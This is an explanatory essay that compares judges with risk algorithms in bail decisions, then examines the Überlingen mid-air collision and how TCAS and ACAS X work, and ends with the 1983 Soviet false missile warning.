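Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judges jail 10 more people and prevent 3 missed court dates. Now suppose the algorithm jails the 10 people with the highest scores among the 90 whom the lenient judges released. We know whether each of those 90 missed court, so we don't have to estimate any outcomes. If 6 of the 10 missed court, jailing them leaves 12 missed court dates, compared with 15 under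 the strict judges, with 80 people released in both cases.

In New York, the stricter judges picked the additional defendants they jailed from across the risk distribution rather than starting with the riskiest. If the algorithm had chosen these defendants, the judges could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates with about half as much extra jailing.

Contraction can test an algorithm that jails some of the people whom lenient judges released, but not one that releases people whom those judges jailed, because nobody observed what they would have done if released. The estimate of 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail is therefore the less secure of the two headline results, since reducing the jail population means releasing people whom judges jailed.

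The comparison is also between a judge and a combination of lenient judges and the algorithm. In the example, the lenient judges chose the first 10 people to jail and the algorithm chose the next 10. If lenient judges are better at spotting the most dangerous defendants, some of the credit is theirs. A judge who does worse in this comparison may have cared about something other than missed court dates.

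### Mistaken predictions or different preferences

Suppose a judge jails a 40-year-old and releases a 20-year-old who is more likely to miss court. The judge may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly but thought jail was worse for the young. Rambachan (2022) proves in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that nobody can tell these explanations apart without further assumptions. If a judge's preferences may depend on everything in the file, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs about risk.

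His test therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect how much a judge minds jailing someone, and that the rest of the file matters only as evidence of risk. The second is that random assignment limits how badly the jailed defendants could have behaved if released.

Suppose lenient judges see 100 defendants of the same race and age group whose files suggest a low risk. They release 95, of whom 5 miss court. Even if the 5 in jail would all have missed court too, the total is at most 10. A stricter judge who sees 100 similar defendants releases 80, of whom 4 miss court, so at most 6 of the 20 in jail, or 30 per cent, would have missed court. If the same judge also releases some people of the same race and age group with worse files, and 35 per cent of them miss court, the judge has released a riskier group and jailed a safer one.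 What the judge saw in the courtroom can't explain this, because a judge with accurate beliefs would have used it to keep the riskier people in jail.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 in total. Depending on which characteristics could affect the judges' preferences, 48 to 56 per cent of them failed. After a correction for running many tests at once, 20 to 32 per cent failed, or 5 to 8 judges. When new arrests were counted as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent failed. These are minimum figures, because the test sets only loose limits on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so a judge can make mistakes and still pass.

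The judges' decisions imply beliefs about risk that differed too little between the defendants with the safest files and those with the riskiest. Such a judge must overestimate the risk of the safest-looking defendants, underestimate the risk of the riskiest-looking ones, or both. In every case the worst violation was among defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and for most of the judges it involved Black defendants. All the judges passed the test in the middle of the range.

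This is a fairer test than comparing one algorithm with all the judges as a group. Rambachan points out that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only if all judges have the same preferences and the same quality of private information. But his test can also give a wrong result, as he and Ludwig admit. If married defendants are more likely to miss court but judges think it worse to jail them, and the file doesn't record marriage, a judge could fail the test without having misjudged any risk.

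### Judges who overrule a score

In many American courts, the judge now sees an algorithm's score and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The version of the algorithm they studied, used from 2016 to early 2020, recommended some form of release in at least 84 per cent of cases.

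A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends will see less misconduct among those released, whether or not the judge is any good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the rate of misconduct among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks people by risk in the same order gets zero. A positive number means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

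Selective labels make the second term hard to estimate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. The researchers again rely on random assignment. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct by 10 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see misconduct by 11 per cent. Extending the line to judges who release everybody gives an estimate of 12 per cent for the whole group. The researchers repeat this for many scores.

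On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Almost 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The figure of 90 per cent is only as reliable as the extrapolation behind it, because it depends on inferring how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without extrapolation, it remains possible that none of them would have misbehaved or that all of them would have, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Nobody thinks either extreme is likely, and the results hold up whether the extrapolation uses straight lines, curves or a more cautious method that extends only as far as the most lenient judge.

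The good judges are much like the others in experience, politics, demographic profile and leniency, though far fewer of them used to work in law enforcement. They overrule the algorithm about as often, for defendants whose files look much the same. The difference seems to lie in how they use information that isn't in the file.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a second algorithm to imitate each group of judges using only the file. Judges should do better than their imitation if their private information is useful, and worse if it is mostly noise, because the imitation doesn't have that information. The good judges did better than their imitation, and the other judges did worse.

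The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more people whose files suggested a low risk, but misconduct didn't measurably fall. In a survey, they gave more weight than the good judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on how judges predict, similarly concludes that judges pick up irrelevant signals in court as well as useful ones.

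Sometimes a judge knows more than the algorithm only because the file is wrong or incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) looks at decisions in Harris County, Texas, that models of the judges' behaviour couldn't explain. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases. In all of them, the file contained an error, the defendant had charges in another county, or the judge had mentioned a detail missing from the data. This suggests that a good part of what looks like inconsistency is a reaction to facts the algorithm doesn't have, though it doesn't prove that the judges decided correctly. A more accurate and complete database would remove some of the judges' advantage.

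### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Unlike these studies, a trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, controlled who saw a score. They reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases and decided without it in the rest. The assessment is a widely used set of scores for the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The first results covered 1,891 cases.

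Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that it made decisions milder for women and harsher for men with high scores. They also found that the recommendations might be too severe unless one considers a new crime very harmful.

Randomising the scores doesn't remove selective labels, since a defendant in jail still has no outcome to observe. But it shows what the score adds, because the two groups of cases differ systematically only in whether the judge saw it. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate. A large language model also did worse than the judge.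 *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour's 2025 commentary on that paper, explains that such work is difficult because the data come from the same system of decisions that the new tool is meant to improve.

This result can be reconciled with the finding that 90 per cent of judges should not have overridden the algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed and compare only how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. The Wisconsin comparison tests the recommendations as they stand, including how strict they are, so an algorithm that ranks defendants well can still do worse than a judge if it recommends cash bail too often. The trial also took place in one county, which may have had a good judge.

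In other places, recommendations have changed decisions considerably. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice can be blamed if that person commits a crime, while one who followed the advice can point to it. Under this explanation, judges could follow recommendations to protect themselves, even if they didn't believe the score at all.

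### Arrests, policing and what judges are for

An arrest is an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose 20 per cent of the people released in each of two districts commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. An algorithm trained on arrests will give people in the first district twice the score for the same behaviour, and a calibration check will not reveal the error, because it also uses arrests.

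*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra information can make a risk score worse, contrary to common belief. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, adding the defendant's neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest but may make predictions of crime less accurate.

Kleinberg and colleagues' partial reply is that their main outcome, missing court, is recorded by the court itself and so doesn't depend directly on where the police patrol. They also report that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Angelova and colleagues get similar results whether they count only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. It would be odd for biased policing to produce the same pattern in all of these outcomes.

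But missing court is a flawed measure too, since someone who was ill or couldn't get off work counts the same as someone who fled. Nearly every such score also uses past arrests, so unequal policing can still affect it.

Judges may also have aims other than prediction, such as sparing a single parent or satisfying voters. The usual answer is that the law doesn't allow this. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who jails safer people for some other reason is still failing at the job. The researchers also found similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so sympathy for one group is an unlikely explanation.

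Elections seem to influence judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. A change in the judges' beliefs about risk seems an unlikely explanation.

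Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that using machine learning to decide people's fates by predicting their individual behaviour is presumptively illegitimate. They argue that whoever wants to do it has to justify it, and that better accuracy would not be enough. But some of the same complaints apply to a judge's unaided guess, which is also a prediction about an individual. The objection is strongest where a court could avoid choosing between jail and release. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study more often released people on condition that they got treatment or counselling, which is meant to lower the risk, not just estimate it.

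### Which cases should go to whom

Rambachan's results suggest one way to divide decisions between judges and algorithms. He estimates that if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed his test, but only in cases of very high or very low predicted risk, outcomes would be at least as good as before and up to 20 per cent better. He scores outcomes by a weighted average of missed court dates and people in jail, and takes the worst case that the data allow. Replacing those judges in every case could make outcomes up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weight given to jailing people needlessly. The algorithm helps when the file indicates very high or very low risk and the judge doesn't react enough. In cases between these extremes, what the judge sees in court may be more useful than the file.

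Dividing cases more finely requires knowing whether the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a simple test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same file and swaps the expert's two predictions. If the expert knows nothing beyond the file, the swapped predictions should be about as accurate as the originals, so if they are reliably worse, the expert must be using something else. They applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with stomach or bowel bleeding, and found that the doctors knew things that the standard risk score left out. The test is harder to run in bail because it needs the outcome of both cases in a pair.

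*Learning to defer* builds the division into the algorithm. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel set out the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In addition to its usual answers, the algorithm can pass a case to a person, and training teaches it when to do so. For a case with file $x$, it should pass when

$$E[\text{loss of the person} \mid x] < E[\text{loss of the algorithm} \mid x]$$

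This is different from passing on the cases about which the algorithm is least certain. Suppose there are 100 cases of each of three kinds:

| Kind of case | Algorithm's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Long local record | 10 | 15 |
| Charges in another county | 30 | 20 |
| No record at all | 35 | 40 |

The algorithm and the judge each make 75 errors when deciding every case alone. If the algorithm hands the judge the two kinds of case where it makes the most errors, people with charges elsewhere and people with no record, the total is 70. If it hands over only the cases with charges elsewhere, where the judge does better, the total is 65. People with no record are hard for both to assess, and the judge makes 5 more errors on them than the algorithm does.

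The method needs to know how often the judge is wrong on each kind of case, which is exactly what selective labels hide. It also has to know which judge. A rule fitted to the average judge in the mid-Atlantic city would hardly ever defer, and would waste the 10 per cent who do better than the algorithm. And judges may behave differently once they receive only the cases that the algorithm passes on. (Formal results on who should decide come up again with supervisors who see less than the machine they oversee.)

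Courts mostly just show the judge a score and leave the decision open. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

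That fits the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm was better than most judges and their involvement made its decisions worse. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current AI systems. Very few of them divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In most, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made every decision.

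The evidence since then is mixed, and how the work is divided seems to matter. In the 2025 Wisconsin analysis, advice did not improve the judge's accuracy. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, also reported in 2025, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent less reading than with the usual two readers for every scan. A court could run a similar trial by randomising which cases go to a judge, but it would still have no outcome for anyone who stayed in jail.

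## The Überlingen collision: a controller and a cockpit warning that disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner received opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and a cockpit computer, with 36 seconds left to act. They obeyed the controller and descended. The crew of a cargo jet on a crossing path followed their own computer's instruction and also descended. The aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard: 69 on a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the two pilots of a DHL Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels.

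For that night, the true risk is the probability of a collision given all the information that the controller, the crews and the computers had between them. For collision warnings in general, it is the long-run frequency of near-collisions, which engineers estimate by simulation.

### One controller at two workstations

Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the night's events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer. The controller worked in Zurich for Skyguide, the Swiss company that managed this part of German airspace. A second controller was also on duty but had gone to rest at about 21:15 (times are UTC, two hours behind local time). Skyguide's management had tolerated this practice for years.

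Technicians were reorganising the computer systems that night. At 21:13 they began switching the controller's radar to a fallback mode, which lacked the visual alarm for aircraft on conflicting paths. Nobody explained to him which functions he would lose. After 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were also off, and the backup telephone system developed a fault.

At 21:26 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was already at that height and would cross the Boeing's path at a right angle. When the Tupolev's crew first called him at 21:30, the aircraft were 64 nautical miles (about 120 km) apart, and one routine instruction would have kept them apart. But he also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, which meant rolling his chair to a second workstation with its own radio frequency and a differently scaled map. He also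 tried seven times to telephone the airport.

The missing alarm would have appeared at about 21:33:00 with its normal settings. The controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend and still keep the aircraft properly separated, so the alarm would have given him most of a minute. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alarm on their own system at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They were not allowed to instruct another centre's aircraft without reaching that centre first. A separate audible alarm sounded in Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it, and later tests found no defect.

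### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision looks imminent.

| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Has not yet acted | TCAS warns of traffic; the crew has been watching the other aircraft on its display | TCAS warns of traffic; the copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
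| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The senior pilot orders a descent | Crew is on the same frequency |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes his instruction | TCAS commands a climb just as the descent begins | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Believes the Tupolev's descent will solve the problem | Descending | TCAS commands a faster descent |
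| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's call | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | Occupied with the Airbus | TCAS commands a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Occupied with the Airbus | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The senior pilot, an instructor, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion. He also told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and to their right, but it was to their left and already descending.

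The controller saw on his radar that the Tupolev was descending, considered the conflict resolved and turned to the Airbus. His estimated risk must have been close to zero. That was reasonable, since he could see one aircraft in level flight and another leaving its altitude. But his radar updated only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not show clearly until 21:35:24. The Boeing crew's radio report overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

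### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS works independently of controllers and ground radar. Each unit sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their identity and altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. Repeating this every second or so shows how fast the other aircraft is approaching. The time to closest approach is then roughly

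$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

At the Tupolev and the Boeing's altitude, TCAS warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the projected closest approach and commands a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds. At 21:34:56 the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. At that speed they would meet in 36 seconds, which is when they collided.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS picks a manoeuvre. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and chooses whichever leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then looks for the gentlest command in that direction that leaves enough vertical distance. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

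If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link. The unit with the lower identification number chooses its manoeuvre first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other must choose a compatible one. This prevents the two computers from choosing the same direction, but both aircraft can still climb or both descend if one crew doesn't follow its instruction.

### When only one crew obeys

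Simple arithmetic gives the approximate vertical distance for different combinations of decisions. The first two rows assume the standard five-second reaction and a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The third uses the Tupolev's actual descent.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical distance when their paths cross |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs (TCAS) | Descends (TCAS) | about 1,500 feet |
| Climbs (TCAS) | Stays level | about 800 feet |
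| Descends (controller) | Stays level | about 1,100 feet |
| Stays level | Stays level | about 50 feet |
| Descends (controller) | Descends (TCAS) | none |

The BFU reached the same conclusions. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

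If only one crew obeys TCAS, this therefore helps as long as the other aircraft flies straight on. If the other crew is already manoeuvring and happens to choose the same direction, it can be worse than neither crew obeying. At Überlingen, either the controller's instructions or those from TCAS would have worked alone, but one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided.

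Each party was missing a fact that another had (a hidden state). The controller could not see what TCAS had commanded. Engineers had designed an automatic link to send the commands to the ground, but it was not yet in use, so he depended on the pilots' radio calls. The TCAS computers had no input for a controller's instructions, so they could not account for his telling one crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height against a dark sky. Their navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

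The Boeing's crew could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. But their own TCAS command came just as his first instruction ended, and their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS command.

The Tupolev's crew could in principle have worked out the missing fact. TCAS units choose opposite directions, so a command to climb was strong evidence that the other aircraft, if it had TCAS, had been told to descend. Xu's example of the braking truck is similar, in that the driver sees the truck brake but doesn't consider what that implies about a hidden vehicle. This inference was a lot to expect in a few seconds from people who had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, while a controller was urging them to descend faster.

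### The reversal that never came

TCAS could already reverse a command that was making matters worse. If the Boeing's unit had told its crew to climb instead, the aircraft could still have missed each other. But the version they carried, version 7, reversed a command only if all of these conditions held:

- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first command, and at least 4 remained before the projected collision;
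- the new direction promised more vertical distance than the old one, and more than 100 feet;
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically, in the order that suited the new direction.

The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, never far enough apart to meet the last condition. The rule blocked a reversal when two aircraft were descending at the same height, which was when it was most needed. The designers restricted reversals because pilots would soon stop trusting a system that kept changing its instructions.

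Engineers had developed a correction, change proposal 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with this change and found that TCAS would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it, even if the other crew had kept ignoring TCAS.

The 2008 standard for TCAS version 7.1 included a later form of the correction. European rules required airliners already in service to have version 7.1 by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

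### A near miss in Japan, and rules that pointed both ways

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights, which carried 677 people between them, and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The pilots saw each other's aircraft in daylight, and the 747 dived beneath the DC-10, passing within about 135 metres. Roughly 100 people on the 747 were hurt.

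This near miss had shown precisely how TCAS could fail, but the international rules still did not clearly tell pilots what to do. The BFU compared the guidance in force in July 2002:

| Document | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| International operating procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep their "best judgement and full authority" |
| Technical annex to the international rules | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS command |
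| Manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must not delay in following its commands |
| Tupolev operating manual | Following the controller is among the most important means of avoiding collisions; manoeuvring against TCAS is prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | Obey at once, and never manoeuvre against TCAS |

The Tupolev's manual therefore supported both sides of the argument in the cockpit. It also described the response to a climb command as a recommendation. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the crew had little experience with it. That year the two pilots at the controls had made 12 and 4 flights in regions where it was compulsory. The Boeing's captain had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator the week before.

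The BFU argued that the only sensible procedure was for crews to obey a TCAS command immediately and then tell the controller. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now follow the command even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, controllers must stop issuing instructions that would change the aircraft's path.

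The rule to follow TCAS over the controller lets two crews who can't talk to each other know in advance which instruction the other will follow. A rule that everyone obeys the controller could also do this, and the controller's instruction at Überlingen would have worked if everyone had followed it. TCAS is still the better choice for the last half-minute because it updates every second instead of every 12, it coordinates both aircraft, and by the time it issues a command, the controller's separation has usually failed.

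The reasons for obeying TCAS do not apply to every automated warning. An officer was right to disbelieve the missile warning of 1983, but nobody else's safety depended on his obeying it. TCAS coordinates its instructions to two aircraft, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew following theirs. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder and does not map the terrain. If it conflicts with a ground-proximity warning, pilots obey the ground-proximity warning.

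### Measuring the benefit

Collisions between airliners are too rare to show whether one version of TCAS is better than another. Katz and colleagues put the current rate at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet transport aircraft, which fly some 75 million hours a year. That implies about one collision every nine years, so even a large improvement would take decades to detect.

Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions in simulation. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. The standard measure is the *risk ratio*:

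$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine-tenths of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it adds more risk than it removes. The numerator includes near-collisions that the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent.

Researchers need realistic encounters to estimate the ratio. For recent models, they took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, extracted the occasions when aircraft came close, and fitted statistical models to the aircraft's movements. The models preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A computer then generates many new encounters from the models and simulates each one with and without TCAS.

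If a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, estimating that probability by simulation takes billions of runs. Researchers can instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and give each one less weight when calculating the result. This gives the right answer because the researchers know exactly how they selected the sample.

Katz and colleagues cite published estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a near-collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Out of 1,000 encounters that would have been near-collisions without TCAS, about 125 would still be near-collisions in the first case and about 16 in the second.

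The second figure describes TCAS together with obedient pilots, so it underestimates the risk if real crews are less reliable. Suppose that in one encounter in ten, one crew ignores its command and flies on as if it had no TCAS. The risk ratio becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.016 + 0.1 \times 0.125 \approx 0.027$$

and the benefit falls from a factor of 62 to about 37. Now suppose instead that everyone responds except in one encounter in a hundred, where one crew does the opposite of its command and a near-collision always follows. The ratio is then 0.99 × 0.016 + 0.01, or about 0.026. At worst, then, a crew that manoeuvres against TCAS does about nine times as much damage to the average as one that ignores it. This is a rough calculation, since not every contrary manoeuvre would end in a near-collision, but some would also create danger in encounters that were otherwise safe.

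### ACAS X: acting on uncertain positions

Version 7.1 corrected one rule in a program of many interacting rules, where even a small change can have effects that are hard to predict. TCAS also uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and projects it forward in a straight line. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of the hand-written rules for choosing manoeuvres with a large table of numerical penalties.

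Each entry in the table gives the expected penalty for one command in one situation. For vertical commands, a situation consists of the two aircraft's difference in height, their vertical speeds, the previous command and the time until they are horizontally close. A collision has a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing a command has a smaller one, so that the program does not alarm pilots needlessly.

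A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. For every combination of situation and command one second before that moment, it averages the penalties of the situations that might follow, weighted by their probability. It then repeats the calculation for two seconds before, and so on. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late and for unexpected changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed.

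In flight, the sensors never establish the situation exactly, so ACAS X works with a set of possible situations and a probability for each. If $b(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of command $a$ in that situation, it chooses the command with the lowest value of

$$\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)$$

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the other aircraft is slightly below and a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly above. Climbing carries a penalty of 1 if it is below and 20 if it is above, and waiting another second carries a penalty of 5 either way. The expected penalty for climbing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, so waiting is better. If the next measurement raises the chance that the other aircraft is below to 90 per cent, the expected penalty for climbing falls to 2.9 and the program commands a climb. A program that used only the best estimate would have commanded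 a climb both times. With the real table, the program likewise sometimes delays a command when two aircraft are at nearly the same height.

This approach handles uncertainty about position much better than uncertainty about intention. In the model as Katz and colleagues describe it, the other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random, with no tendency up or down, but a crew deliberately following a controller does not fly that way. ACAS X would detect the resulting descent and could weigh the disadvantage of reversing a command against the growing risk of collision, but like TCAS, it has no access to the controller's instructions.

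The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it, flew 279 scripted encounters with the version meant to replace TCAS, and then flew that version across the United States for nine months. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method they used on prototypes, in which a second program learns by trial and error to steer simulated encounters towards the most likely near-collisions. This method finds weaknesses that random simulation might take a very long time to reach, but it cannot prove that none remain.

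*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that ACAS X reduces the risk of a near-collision more than TCAS does, and Katz and colleagues report a dramatic fall in unwanted alerts. Neither gives a figure for the improvement. Fewer unwanted alerts should also improve safety, because pilots who often receive unnecessary commands have reason to hesitate over a necessary one.

The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and US regulators have since issued the technical order that lets manufacturers build it. But replacing equipment across the world's fleets is slow. In October 2025 the rules still required TCAS. Katz and colleagues expected TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrived, which is why the two systems coordinate in the same way.

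ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is meant to fill another gap. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in the first mid-air collision involving a jet transport anywhere in the world in nine years. TCAS worked as intended, but it is designed to withhold climb and descend commands below about 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet.

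## The false missile warning of 1983: an officer who disbelieved the computer

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was right to disbelieve his computer, unlike the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, who should have obeyed theirs. He was on duty just after midnight on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, followed by four more. Petrov judged that the report was false, and no missiles came.

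The true risk that night was the probability of an attack given everything investigators learned later, which is zero. For warning systems in general, the true risk is the long-run share of warnings that are real.

### What Petrov could check

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites designed to detect the heat of American missile engines. According to an article on armscontrol.ru, the Soviet Union had connected these satellites to its command system only that year. Soviet ground radars could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most about 15 minutes to react. The satellites were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes.

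At first, Petrov had no independent evidence to compare with the satellites' reports. If the missiles were real, the radars would confirm them only after half the warning time had passed.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists three reasons he later gave for his decision: an American first strike would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, not five; he doubted the new satellite technology; and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The last reason cannot have counted for much in the first few minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. He also told the Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). It is hard to know how much of this reasoning he did that night rather than afterwards.

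Investigators traced the error to sunlight on high clouds. In a rare alignment with the satellites' elongated orbits, the light resembled the exhaust of a missile. Engineers later corrected the fault by cross-checking with a satellite that stays above a fixed point on the equator.

### What rests on his word

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units and was the first to hear Petrov's report, made the false alarm public in the 1990s, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on Petrov's memory. But most of the details come from Petrov. In an interview in the Sun Journal, he said he felt weak in the legs and had to shout at his staff to sit down and get back to work. He also said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping the log, and that they never rewarded him because they would then have had to punish the people who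 built the system.

Accounts differ on what the officer's job was. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that he was supposed to alert his superiors. According to the article on armscontrol.ru, his centre had to validate the satellites' warnings before passing them on. Whether he disobeyed orders or did his job depends on which account is right. It is also unclear whether he reported the alarm to his superiors as false at the time or waited.

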